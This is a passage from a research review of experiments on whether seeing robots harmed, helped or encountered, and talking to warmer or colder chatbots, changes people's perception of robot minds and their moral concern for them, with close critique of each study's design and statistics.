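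Neither judgment measures moral concern for George, because most participants did not believe that he could feel pain. Many of them must have objected to something else, such as malice or waste. In Experiment 1, they could also have objected to a man wrecking a rival's work. That cannot explain the result of Experiment 2, where Dr. Richardson had built the robot himself and people still thought the stabbing was wrong.

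If people objected mainly because of George's perceived feelings, stabbing the emotional version should have seemed clearly worse to them. In both experiments the results leaned that way without reaching significance (*p* = .079 and .082). Combined, the two results would give a *p*-value of about .01, so a small effect may be real. But it could also arise because re-oiling an emotional robot seems especially kind. In Experiment 2, Dr. Richardson was rated higher for looking after the emotional George (3.40 out of 5 for helpfulness and kindness) than the unemotional one (3.06), but George's emotions made no reliable difference to Dr. Richardson's rating when he stabbed the robot.

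### Wounds on a robot's face

Pictures can show an injury without showing who caused it. *Avatars in Pain* (Swiderska and Küster, 2018) compared images of robotic and humanlike faces with and without a wound, and found that people attributed more mind to the wounded faces. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) then varied the injury and the intention toward the face separately. Each of 253 participants saw one computer-generated face, either human or robotic, with or without a burn on one side. A hand in the picture either pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower.

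The burn raised participants' ratings of pain by about 0.40 standard deviations, of mind by about 0.33, and of their own empathy by about 0.39. The next table shows results averaged across the taser and flower pictures.

| Rating (1–7) | Robot, burned | Robot, unharmed | Human, burned | Human, unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for pain | 2.61 | 2.06 | 5.64 | 4.65 |
| Mind | 2.35 | 2.13 | 4.90 | 4.12 |
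| Empathy | 3.19 | 2.65 | 4.93 | 4.32 |

The robot's ratings rose by about half a point on pain and on empathy but only 0.22 points on mind. The human face's mind rating rose by 0.78 points, whereas the story of Sharon would suggest a drop. The difference between the two increases in mind ratings was not significant (*p* = .139), so the safest conclusion is that an injury did not dehumanize the human face. Ward's reversal for conscious victims may depend on reading about abuse rather than seeing its results.

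Perceived mind did not differ significantly by whether the hand held a taser or a flower (*p* = .113). Dyadic completion is consistent with this result, because kindness also needs a recipient. But a simpler explanation also fits: people take an injury as a sign that a body can feel pain, regardless of who is nearby. A burn on a humanlike face, unlike a dent in a metal panel, may suggest living skin.

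The experiment separates empathy from perceived mind but does not directly measure moral concern. The closest measure was participants' rating of how right or wrong the hand's action was. They rated pointing a taser at the robot 3.63, only slightly more wrong than neutral, and pointing it at the human 2.29.

### Distress at a crying dinosaur

The best-known experiment on watching robot abuse measured what people felt at the time. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed participants two videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, one of a person treating it kindly and one of a person torturing it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the study had 40 volunteers, and Pleo purred and babbled when petted and made crying and choking noises when hurt.

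The torture video increased participants' physiological arousal. Afterward, they reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones, and empathic concern for the robot. Half of them had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand. This had no detectable effect on their reactions, but with about 20 people in each half, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

These results show that participants were distressed, and the bodily measures make it unlikely that they merely said what the researchers hoped to hear. The results don't show why they were distressed. Choking noises are unpleasant whatever makes them, and a film of someone tormenting a doll might also upset viewers because the person is cruel. The main measures also didn't cover whether participants thought Pleo could suffer or what they thought anyone owed it.

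In other experiments, participants mistreated the robot themselves. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes how Wieringa and colleagues asked people to shake a robot violently. Sometimes the robot did nothing, and sometimes it made pitiful sounds and showed other signs of pain. People pitied it more when it seemed to suffer, and they were less willing to shake it again. Wieringa says that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that simulates distress, but that even the right manipulation makes them only slightly more inclined to believe it is in pain. A person can therefore feel guilty about hurting a machine while believing it felt nothing. Reluctance to shake the robot again, like the pause before striking a toy robot, is harder to interpret because stopping also ends the noise.

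### Kicking Spot and hitting Atlas

In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released videos of its staff kicking Spot, a four-legged robot, and shoving the humanoid Atlas with a hockey stick to show how well the robots kept their balance. Many viewers protested on social media, and the animal rights group PETA commented that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate. Online outrage is poor evidence about viewers who felt nothing and didn't post, so Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, randomly assigned 160 people to watch one of five videos. Two showed someone mistreating Spot or Atlas, two showed the same robots unharmed, and one showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

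The team measured perceived mind and moral concern separately. For moral concern, participants rated whether the robot deserved compassion and fairness and whether it deserved protection from harm. These questions are closer to the subject of this report than anything in the George experiments.

Seeing a robot harmed had no significant overall effect on how much mind participants perceived in it (*p* = .649). Participants thought the robot Spot was less conscious when they saw someone kick it than when they saw it unharmed (*p* = .006). But the unharmed Spot was opening a door, which probably made it look clever, so the kicking may not explain this difference.

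People who saw someone mistreat Atlas thought it deserved more compassion and protection than did people who saw it unharmed (*p* = .002). The reported statistics imply an effect on moral concern of roughly *d* = 0.8. The interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 1.3, because each group had only about 32 people. For Spot, the effect was close to zero (about −0.1). Averaged over the two robots, it was about 0.33 and narrowly missed significance (*p* = .061).

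The result for Atlas is the best evidence in this group of experiments that seeing abuse can raise moral concern, and concern rose without a detectable increase in perceived mind. Küster and colleagues connect this with relational ethics, the view that a being's moral status depends on its relations with others rather than on properties such as consciousness. A less philosophical explanation is that viewers have a more obvious reason to say a robot deserves protection from harm when they have just seen it attacked than when they have watched it walk around unthreatened.

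The lack of an effect on perceived mind is only weak evidence against Ward's theory, which concerns intentional harm. Viewers could see that the engineers were testing a product. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), viewers rated the treatment of Atlas 3.13 and the treatment of Spot 3.91, which is almost neutral. People who see little wrong in how a robot is treated have little reason to think of it as a victim.

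All the questions about compassion and protection concerned the robot in the video. No one has tested whether sympathy for a battered Atlas extends to other robots, as belief in Corion's feelings did to a small extent.

### Repairing a housework robot

If a kind act needs a beneficiary, just as an immoral act needs a victim, then helping a robot should make people more willing to believe that it can feel pleasure. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested this in a single experiment with 129 people in Japan. Participants read about HK-12, a humanlike robot that cleans a relative's home and plays with the children. The robot breaks down and moves its arms meaninglessly. In the helping version someone repairs it, and in the comparison version someone moves it to the next room. That person was "you" for some participants and the relative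 for others.

People who imagined repairing the robot themselves rated its capacity for pleasure higher (*p* = .004), but reading about a relative repairing it had no significant effect (*p* = .872). Results were similar on a five-item scale of moral rights, which included whether HK-12 deserved compassion and whether harming it was wrong. People who imagined repairing the robot scored higher than those who imagined moving it (*p* = .039), but reading about a relative repairing it again had no significant effect (*p* = .730).

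This scale measures moral concern fairly directly, and the effect looks large. But the reported statistics imply that only about 54 people imagined acting themselves. With that sample, *d* ≈ 0.57 with an interval from about 0.03 to 1.1, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. The difference between actors and observers was also not quite significant for moral rights (*p* = .071).

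It was significant for reluctance to throw away a working HK-12 (*p* = .010). People who imagined repairing the robot were more reluctant than those who imagined moving it (*p* = .031). Judging from the figures, observers were slightly less reluctant when the relative repaired it, though not significantly so. Participants were very unwilling to hit HK-12 with a bat whatever they had read, so that question had little room to show an effect.

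The wording of the vignette could also explain the actors' results. The helping version read "You worried about HK-12 and repaired it with a screwdriver", while the comparison version mentioned only moving it. Participants in the helping group therefore read that they cared about the robot shortly before answering questions about how much they cared. A fairer comparison would mention worry in both versions or in neither.

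Tanibe and colleagues also report that perceived pleasure accounted for the effect on moral rights, but the evidence is again a correlation between two ratings made within minutes of each other. They suggest that reading about someone else's good deed may be too dull to make people think about intentions, since bad events generally affect people more strongly than good ones. That would explain why observing help had no effect here, while observing harm raised the pain ratings in the George experiments. No experiment has yet compared harming, helping and leaving a robot alone in the same story.

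### When bystanders step in

Disapproving of robot abuse is easier than interrupting it, because interrupting means confronting another person. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people 16 videos of a human and a robot being abused in matching ways and found no significant difference in how immoral the abuse seemed. In *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021) compared human and robot bullying. Most participants described both as wrong but were less willing to intervene for the robot.

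Two teams staged abuse in front of participants to see how they would respond. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) had 48 people do a memory task with a robot that was either empathetic about their performance or indifferent to it. An actor working for the researchers then mistreated the robot verbally and physically. The robot either ignored the abuse, reacted emotionally or briefly shut down.

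Tan and colleagues found that more people said they had intervened when the robot had been empathetic, but more people physically moved the robot in response to the abuse when it had been indifferent. If the groups were equal, each had 24 people, too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than 30 versus 70 percent. People also gave a wide range of reasons for intervening, so even a clear difference would not have been a clear measure of sympathy.

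Tan and colleagues report that participants were more upset when the robot responded to mistreatment by shutting down than when it reacted emotionally or did nothing. They also perceived more verbal mistreatment when it shut down. A sudden shutdown may look like serious injury or death, but it may also look like equipment breaking during an experiment, which could upset even a participant who had no feelings for the robot.

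In *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment* (Connolly, Mocz and colleagues, 2020), participants saw someone abuse a small yellow robot, a Cozmo, while other robots either looked sad or ignored the abuse. People were more likely to step in when the other robots looked sad, but they were no more likely to say that the yellow robot had been mistreated, and they reported no more empathy for it. The sad robots may have prompted people to step in by signaling that a reaction was appropriate.

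Any such result depends on what counts as an intervention. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* says the team separated strong interventions from weak ones. Strong interventions included physically stopping the abuse, saying "Don't do that", and making the researcher question what was going on. Weak ones included touching the robot afterwards to check that it was okay, or thanking the robots for their help. One remark classed as strong was "Wait, did they tell us to shake it?", but someone who asks that may be trying to protect the robot or may just want to follow the instructions correctly.

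## A video about robot minds and a story about hazardous work

In most of the experiments on harm, one person hurt one robot for no good reason. Real machines more often break down doing useful work, with no cruelty intended. In the last of six experiments in *Anti Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) told people about robots that die doing such work, and moral concern for the robots fell sharply. Most of the six experiments asked people to imagine robots that nobody could tell apart from humans.

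People initially attribute little mind to such robots. In an earlier experiment in the series, two groups saw the same photograph of a woman who worked in a pharmacy. Those who thought she was human gave her an average of 8.60 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, while those who read that she was an advanced robot gave her 1.68. The team calls this tendency anti-robot speciesism. It overlaps with substratism but is broader because it covers beliefs about what a robot's mind is like as well as judgments about how much the robot matters.

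### A professor's argument for robot minds

The fourth experiment tested whether an argument could change those beliefs. Two hundred people watched one of two videos of a professor. In one, the professor argued that robots could have conscious minds, because the human mind consists entirely of physical processes that a machine could reproduce. In the other, the professor argued that they could not, because the mind has non-material aspects. Participants then wrote about why the arguments they had heard were likely to be true. Finally, they saw a picture of Erica, a humanoid robot, and read that such robots were approaching perfect human likeness and already worked in shops and hotels.

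| Average rating (0–10) | After "robots could not" | After "robots could" | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 | 1.26 |
| Comfort in a store with robot staff | 3.88 | 5.11 | 0.45 |
| Comfort in a restaurant with robot staff | 3.71 | 5.19 | 0.51 |
| Interest in a robot companion | 1.87 | 3.50 | 0.61 |
| Feeling that robots blur the line between humans and machines | 4.08 | 5.06 | 0.35 |
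| How convincing the video was | 6.82 | 5.82 | −0.43 |

The effect on belief is large, but the writing exercise probably inflated it, because someone who has just explained why robots could be conscious will look inconsistent if they then deny it. The study also had no group that watched neither video, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the skeptical video lowering belief.

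That possibility is serious because viewers found the skeptical video more convincing and its speaker more knowledgeable. De Freitas and colleagues argue that this made their test conservative, but a persuasive case against robot minds should lower viewers' belief in them, which widens the gap between the groups. The skeptical video may also have been no better made, and people may have rated it highly because they already agreed with it.

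People who watched the video in favor of robot minds felt more strongly that robots blur the line between humans and machines, but they were also more comfortable with robots. They did not see robots as a greater threat to jobs or safety. None of these ratings measures moral concern.

The closest thing to a behavioral measure was a donation. The researchers promised to give a dollar on each participant's behalf and let the participant choose between two real organizations. Half of those who watched the video in favor of robot minds chose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, compared with 40 percent of those who watched the skeptical one. The difference was not significant (*p* = .201), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 percentage points lower to 24 points higher. Detecting a true difference of ten points would take about 390 people in each group,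 nearly four times as many as took part.

Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The society's name suggests that it protects robots, but the researchers described it as working to advance the development of humanlike robots. They described the alternative, the Center for the Study of Existential Risk, as working to prevent that development. Someone newly persuaded that robots could suffer might well choose the center to keep such robots from being built.

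### Finding out that an employee is a robot

In the fifth experiment, some people saw a picture of an employee they believed was human. They rated how comfortable they would be with the employee's service, how likely they would be to visit the store and whether they would recommend it. They then learned that the employee was a perfectly humanlike robot and answered again. The final sample of 610 also included people who knew from the start that the employee was a robot and people who believed throughout that it was human.

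The human averaged 6.44 out of 10, and the robot that people knew was a robot from the start averaged 5.67. The robot that people at first thought was a person averaged 5.53, so the initial belief brought no benefit. The interval around the difference between the two robots excludes a benefit of more than about 0.15 standard deviations.

The surprise may have annoyed people and so hidden a small benefit. Two days before the experiment, participants had filled in a substratism questionnaire with items such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". The 65 percent who scored highest rated the openly described robot 1.27 points lower than the human, while the others' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. But participants rated the surprise robot poorly whatever their score. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that even people who had nothing against robots felt deceived.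 Answering the same questions twice may also have created a demand effect.

The result is about willingness to shop somewhere, and participants saw only a picture, so it provides little evidence about whether people would come to care about a machine by getting to know it over time.

### Robots that die in radioactive mines

The sixth experiment did measure moral concern. Participants read that humans had created a robot "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally" and watched a video in which the robot, played by an AI-generated avatar, introduced itself. One group learned nothing more. A second read that the robots' parts deteriorate over time until the robots die. A third read that these robots go to places too dangerous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where the damage leads to "a premature and inevitable death".

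| Average rating (0–100) | No further information | Robots wear out naturally | Robots die in mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to comprehend harm | 47.21 | 48.58 | 40.05 |
| Moral concern | 51.14 | 49.49 | 35.32 |

The moral concern score averages agreement with four statements about what would be morally wrong, such as intentionally harming the robot when this could be avoided. The mining story lowered the score by 0.57 standard deviations compared with no further information and by 0.50 compared with natural wear, and both differences were highly significant. Natural wear made no detectable difference, so mentioning death alone can't explain the drop.

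The effect of 0.57 is nearly twice as large as the average effect of describing Corion as able to feel, and in the opposite direction. The two aren't strictly comparable, because these participants judged the same robots they had read about. The team also excluded 81 of its 600 recruits for failing a question about the scenario, which they answered after giving their ratings. If the people excluded from the mining group were unusually sympathetic to robots, the exclusions would exaggerate the effect, though only a marked imbalance could produce a difference this large.

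### Motivated denial of mind

De Freitas and colleagues explain the drop as motivated denial of mind, an idea from research on meat eating. Most people think it is wrong to hurt a being that can suffer. When they benefit from hurting one, the conflict between their behavior and that belief causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. People can relieve it by changing what they do, but it is often easier to decide that the being has less of a mind and therefore matters less. On this account, people who read about the mines felt uneasy about using the robots and persuaded themselves that the robots would not understand what was happening to them.

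Research on animals supports this account well. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, had people eat either dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate beef then felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general. *Don't mind meat?* (2012), the model for the mining experiment, reports that people denied animals' minds more when they expected to eat meat soon. Both experiments varied whether the participants themselves benefited, which a test of motive requires.

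The same 2012 paper reports a simpler experiment, in which meat eaters rated an animal as having less of a mind when it was going to be slaughtered than when it was going to live in a paddock. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated this experiment with 959 meat eaters and found an effect of 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original. They did not repeat the 2012 experiment in which people expected to eat meat, so their result confirms that an animal's intended use affects how much of a mind people think it has, but not that discomfort is the reason.

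The mining experiment resembles the slaughter experiment in this respect. Participants did not run a mine or, as far as they knew, stand to gain from one, and the researchers did not measure whether they felt uneasy. The drop in perceived mind can also account for only just over a quarter of the drop in concern. People who read about the mines rated the robots' capacity to comprehend harm 7.2 points lower than people who learned nothing more. Within each group, each extra point on that scale was associated with about 0.58 points more moral concern. The drop in perceived mind should therefore have lowered concern by 7.2 × 0.58 ≈ 4.2 points, but concern fell by 15.8.

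In defense of the account, the questions about comprehension were rather intellectual. One was whether the robot would grasp "the existential significance" of wear and tear in its body. Nobody asked whether the robots could feel pain, which people may have denied much more strongly than comprehension.

### Purpose, expendability and human lives

Readers of the mining story also learned what the robots were for. If engineers build a machine to be destroyed in a mine, a reader may infer, even without feeling guilty, that the engineers thought it expendable and had reasons to think so.

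Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, tried to separate such an inference from guilt. They asked 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, which none of them was likely to have eaten. Some read only basic facts about the animal, and some also read that storms often knock it out of trees and kill it. Others read that local people eat tree kangaroos killed by storms, or that local people hunt them for food.

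Readers thought the tree kangaroo less able to suffer if it was food, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Whether people hunted it or found it dead made no detectable difference, and neither did death by storm alone. Categorizing an animal as food may draw attention to its tenderness and flavor and away from its pain. De Freitas and colleagues adapted their questions about comprehending harm from research of this kind, so their result could have the same cause. The effect on judgments of whether the animal deserved moral treatment was weaker, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and not significant (*p* = .097). Readers who ate other animals may also have had some motive to believe that food animals in general don't suffer.

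There is evidence that a robot's purpose affects how people regard it even when nobody comes to harm. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, found that people credited robots with more emotion when the robots had a social function than when they had an economic function or no stated function. People were also more likely to want robots with high social value protected from harm. Participants in the conjoint experiment also favored beings made for companionship. But these results mainly show that a social purpose increases people's concern for a robot, not that an industrial purpose reduces it.

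Another explanation is that people valued the robots as much as before but valued the miners more. In the story, the mines are too hazardous for humans, so keeping the robots out might mean sending people in. One of the four statements was that it would be wrong to let the robot die if it could be avoided. Readers who disagreed may have been thinking of the human who would otherwise die. Another statement condemned exploiting the robot "for personal gain", which seems less wrong when exploiting it saves somebody's life.

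The comparison groups can't separate these explanations, because no one read about robots that mined safely or robots that people destroyed for no benefit. If safe mining lowered concern as much as deadly mining, purpose would be the likely cause. If only deadly mining lowered it, researchers would still need to vary whether the work spared human lives and whether the participants profited from it.

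### Why harm sometimes raises concern and sometimes lowers it

Most earlier evidence seemed to conflict with the mining experiment's result. Ladak and colleagues list five studies to support the idea that people show more moral consideration or empathy for robots that someone has damaged, tortured or helped. One of these recorded empathy through electrical activity in the brain. Several measured perceived mind or distress more directly than moral concern. The four experiments in the next table illustrate the conflict.

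| Story or image | Who caused the harm | Who gained | Victim | Effect on perceived mind | Effect on moral concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing of George (described) | A cruel scientist | Nobody else | One named robot | Pain up, mind overall unchanged | Not measured |
| Burned robot face (shown) | Unknown | Nobody | One robot | Up | Not measured directly |
| Atlas and Spot videos (shown) | Engineers | A company testing its product | One robot at a time | No overall change | Up for Atlas, not for Spot |
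| Radioactive mines (described) | The people who send the robots | Humans spared the work | A whole class of robots | Down | Down |

The conflict may come partly from differences in the questions. The harm-made mind effect mostly concerns pain, while participants in the mining experiment answered questions about understanding. A person could think that irradiated robots feel more pain than other robots but understand less.

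Another possible reason is how much of a mind the victim had to begin with. According to *The Harm-Made Mind*, harm reduces perceived mind only in victims that plainly have one. The mining story described its robots as mentally indistinguishable from humans, so on this account harm should reduce their perceived mind. The George experiments, which also varied whether he could show emotions, offer some support. In the second experiment by Wieringa and colleagues, harm lowered the average mind rating of the emotional George from 3.58 to 3.39 and raised that of the unemotional George from 2.00 to 2.17. The two changes differ by 0.36 points, with a standard error of about 0.16, which would be significant on its own (*p* ≈ .03). But the first experiment shows hardly any such difference, and the two combined give a *p*-value of about .06. Küster and Swiderska found the opposite tendency with pictures,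 where a burn raised the perceived mind of a human face at least as much as that of a robot.

People's concern for a victim could depend on who causes the harm, because it is easier to condemn a sadist and side with the victim than to condemn one's own society. Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006), in *Not quite human*, found that people saw the victims of a mass killing as less human when their own group was responsible, and that knowing only that many had died did not have this effect. More recent experiments have not reproduced this pattern. Participants attributed negative emotions to harmed members of other groups whether or not the participants felt collectively responsible. No experiment with robots seems to have varied whether the harm comes from an outsider or from people like the participant.

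The central question for motivated denial is who benefits, and so far the direct tests concern meat. There is some evidence on a related question, whether denying a robot's humanness makes people more willing to hurt it. Ouellette (2025), in *From Fiction to Friction*, reports more aggression toward food delivery robots after descriptions that dehumanized them, but making such robots seem more humanlike does not appear to reduce aggression.

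Reading about harm instead of seeing it can't by itself explain the drop in the mining experiment, because George's readers also only read about the harm, and their ratings of his pain went up. It may still matter when combined with the number of victims. The mining story describes an anonymous workforce in a few lines, with no individual to picture. Küster and Swiderska mention soldiers who developed strong feelings for the bomb-disposal robots that took damage on their behalf, and who were affected by seeing one torn apart. Those soldiers benefited from the harm far more directly than any reader of the mining story, so motivated denial should have been strongest in them, but they knew the robot and watched what happened to it. None of the experiments on robots has varied the number of victims, or compared seeing a robot harmed with reading about the same harm.

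## Dealing with an AI directly

People who talk to or work with an AI may come to care how it is treated, whatever they believe about its mind. The soldiers who grew attached to their bomb-disposal robots had worked beside them, while most participants in the experiments described so far never met the machine they were judging. Surveys that link familiarity with AI to moral concern are consistent with this hypothesis but can't show that contact causes the concern.

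### Contact theory and relational ethics

One source of the hypothesis is Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis in psychology, which holds that, under the right conditions, contact between members of different groups reduces hostility between them. Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021) applied it to machines in *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, on the grounds that people often treat computers as if they were human. If the parallel holds, meeting one robot should improve people's attitudes to robots in general. But one of Allport's conditions is that the two sides have equal status, and a chatbot that does whatever its user asks hardly meets it.

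The other source is relational ethics, whose defenders include the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) summarizes both of their views. Gunkel argues that moral standing arises from how people respond to another being in a social encounter, before they know anything about its inner workings. Coeckelbergh argues that a robot can have indirect moral standing because humans, who matter themselves, value it or feel attached to it.

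These claims are about what moral standing depends on, so an experiment in which nobody warmed to a robot would not refute them. But they do suggest that interacting with a machine can change people's moral views of it without first changing their beliefs about its mind, and psychologists can test that prediction.

### Five minutes with Pepper

Sarda Gou and colleagues recruited 40 pairs of people, mostly friends or couples. In half the pairs, one person discussed shampoo with Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, for up to five minutes and then recorded a video about the experience for the other to watch. In the other half, one person did not meet a robot and instead recorded a video about a human they had recently met.

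Everyone twice filled in a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. Among the 20 people who met Pepper, the average fell from 2.82 to 2.48 on a five-point scale, while in the group that met no robot it barely changed (2.80 to 2.79). The reported effect of 0.64 is the change divided by the spread of individual changes. Dividing the difference between the two groups' changes by the spread of scores, as elsewhere in this report, gives a *d* of about 0.5. Watching a friend's video about Pepper had no effect on scores on this questionnaire.

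The team also timed how quickly people sorted pictures of robots together with pleasant or unpleasant words, a test of attitudes that people may not be aware of or willing to state. Scores improved by 0.19 among people who met Pepper and by 0.16 among those who watched a friend's video about it. They also improved by 0.10, though not significantly, among people whose friend's video was about a human, so some of the improvement may come from taking the test twice.

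Neither measure captures moral concern. The questionnaire includes items such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". Someone could lose that unease after a pleasant conversation and still think it is fine to scrap Pepper.

Contact can also worsen attitudes toward robots. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) cites a 2016 study in which contact with a robot made people who already disliked robots more negative about robots in general. An average improvement could therefore hide a decline among the people advocates most want to reach.

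### Imagining a meeting

Psychologists have also tested whether people's attitudes can improve without an actual meeting. In imagined contact, participants picture an encounter with a member of another group. This differs from perspective taking, in which they imagine being that person. In the first study of *Imagined Intergroup Physical Contact Improves Attitudes Toward Immigrants*, people who imagined touching an immigrant's hand showed less bias than people who imagined an outdoor scene. Imagining any touch might have worked as well, so a second study compared imagining touching an immigrant with imagining touching a member of one's own group.

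Manoli and Pauketat describe a 2014 experiment by Wullenkord and Eyssel in which imagining a friendly interaction with a robot led to more positive attitudes and greater willingness to interact. Those outcomes are similar to those in the Pepper study and have the same limitation. The experiment in which people imagined repairing the housework robot HK-12 came closer to moral concern. Its results, though very imprecise, suggest that imagined contact works best when people picture themselves doing something for the robot.

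### Pricing an AI's paintings

Lima and colleagues tested the philosophers' ideas with 448 people and an AI system that generates images. In a preliminary study, 45 people guessed whether a human or an AI had made each image in a set. All the images were AI-made, and the team kept the ten on which guesses were most evenly split.

The first main experiment had 140 participants, who knew that an AI had made the pictures. They priced each picture between $0 and $10,000 and rated the AI's mind from 0 to 4. Half priced the pictures before rating the AI, and the rest did the reverse. If responding to the AI's work changes how people see the AI, those who priced the pictures first should have rated its mind differently from the others.

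| Average rating or price | Rated the mind first | Priced the art first | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to feel (0–4) | 0.25 | 0.42 | .13 |
| Capacity to think and act (0–4) | 1.97 | 1.74 | .15 |
| Ability to experience art (0–4) | 0.88 | 1.29 | .04 |
| Price per picture | $2,149 | $3,244 | .001 |

The order didn't significantly affect the two general ratings of mind. The difference in the ability to experience art disappeared when the analysis accounted for how highly each person had priced the pictures. This experiment didn't measure moral concern.

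The clearest result was in the opposite direction. People who had just answered questions about the system's mind priced its pictures about a third lower than people who had not (*d* = 0.55). Lima and colleagues suggest that the questions drew attention to what the AI lacks, and one participant commented that "knowing that an AI made it devalues [the image]". But both groups knew that an AI had made the pictures, so the questions must have made that fact more prominent or added something to it. A group that first answered a dozen dull questions on another subject would have shown whether the questions about mind caused the lower prices.

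Only the second experiment, with 263 people, measured moral concern. Participants rated whether the system "deserves moral consideration", "deserves protection" and fits four similar descriptions. One group did so before seeing the art. The other three groups first priced the pictures and, after each one, saw the price other people had supposedly given it. Depending on the group, this was the true median price from the first experiment, a third of it or three times as much. The high prices were meant to show that other humans valued the AI's work, as a version of Coeckelbergh's indirect standing.

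Moral concern averaged 1.17 out of 4 overall and did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 66 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more between any two groups, so it is evidence against a large effect but provides little evidence about a small one. The low-price manipulation also failed, because people who saw the low prices revised their own prices no differently from people who saw the true medians.

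One significant difference was in ratings of the system's capacity to think and act, which were 1.31 among people who saw inflated prices and 1.86 among people who rated it before seeing any art. The first group had also seen the pictures by the time they gave their ratings, so the inflated prices may not have caused the difference.

The effect of thinking about the AI's mind did not recur. People shown the true median prices priced the pictures at about $1,980 if they answered the questions about mind first and about $1,930 if they answered them afterward. Lima and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's prices masked the effect. That is plausible, but the evidence for the effect still comes from only one experiment with 140 people.

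Showing people an AI's art is a weak test of a relationship with it, as the team partly acknowledges. The participants looked at ten pictures, and the system that made them never addressed anyone, answered a question or reacted to a price. People can also value a painting without thinking about the painter. Gunkel writes of responding to the face of another being, but the participants saw only the pictures. Coeckelbergh's condition is that a user has developed attachment and empathy toward a robot, and learning that strangers would pay $6,000 for its landscape falls far short of that.

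### Three weeks with Replika

Companion chatbots, which millions of people use for friendship or romance, offer a much better test. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week, which the researchers checked using time-stamped screenshots.

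The trial's design is right for testing whether contact raises moral concern, but it didn't measure moral concern. Its 22 questions about the chatbot covered whether it was conscious, could feel, could plan and act, and seemed humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano were studying how chatbots affect people's social lives, and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

The trial doesn't show how contact affects even perceived humanness. Participants first answered the humanness questions on day 7, so there is no earlier score to compare with, and the published analysis relates the answers to other traits without testing whether scores rose. People who wanted company more on day 1 tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike later (a correlation of 0.40). This is a reason to distrust surveys of existing users, who may have sought out a companion chatbot because they wanted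 company.

Ten minutes a day may not have been enough to form much of a relationship with the chatbot either. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied had kept using Replika, while 40 of 65 word-game players had kept playing the games.

### A warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed an interest in the user.

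| Effect of warm versions compared with cold ones | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem in conversation | 11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Belief that AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings | 4.9 |

The last result is the most relevant here because it concerns AI assistants in general. Most participants still believed that AI is not conscious. Kirk and colleagues report no measure of moral concern, although they note that such shifts in belief could affect future debates about AI's moral status. If the link between perceived experience and moral patiency in the rating study of 26 entities were causal and carried over to these questions, a 4.9-point increase in belief would raise moral concern by about two points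 on a hundred-point scale.

Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the comparison shows the effect of the chatbot's manner, not the effect of talking to an AI in itself. A chatbot that claims to have lived experiences also gives people evidence, however weak, that it has a mind, so some participants may simply have believed what it told them.

To test whether the amount of contact matters, the team ran a second experiment in which 1,506 people had a single session. The warm versions had no significant effect on their belief in AI consciousness (0.9 points, *p* = .40). Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief takes repeated interaction to form. But people who had one session were asked about a month later, whereas those who had repeated sessions were asked right after their last conversation. A single warm conversation might shift belief for a day or two before the effect wears off.

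More contact did not steadily improve people's feelings, either. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the cold ones better. Over the weeks, people also felt less understood, but their sadness at the end of the conversations increased. In an earlier study that Guingrich and Graziano summarize, 118 people chatted with a bot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and liked it less as time went on.

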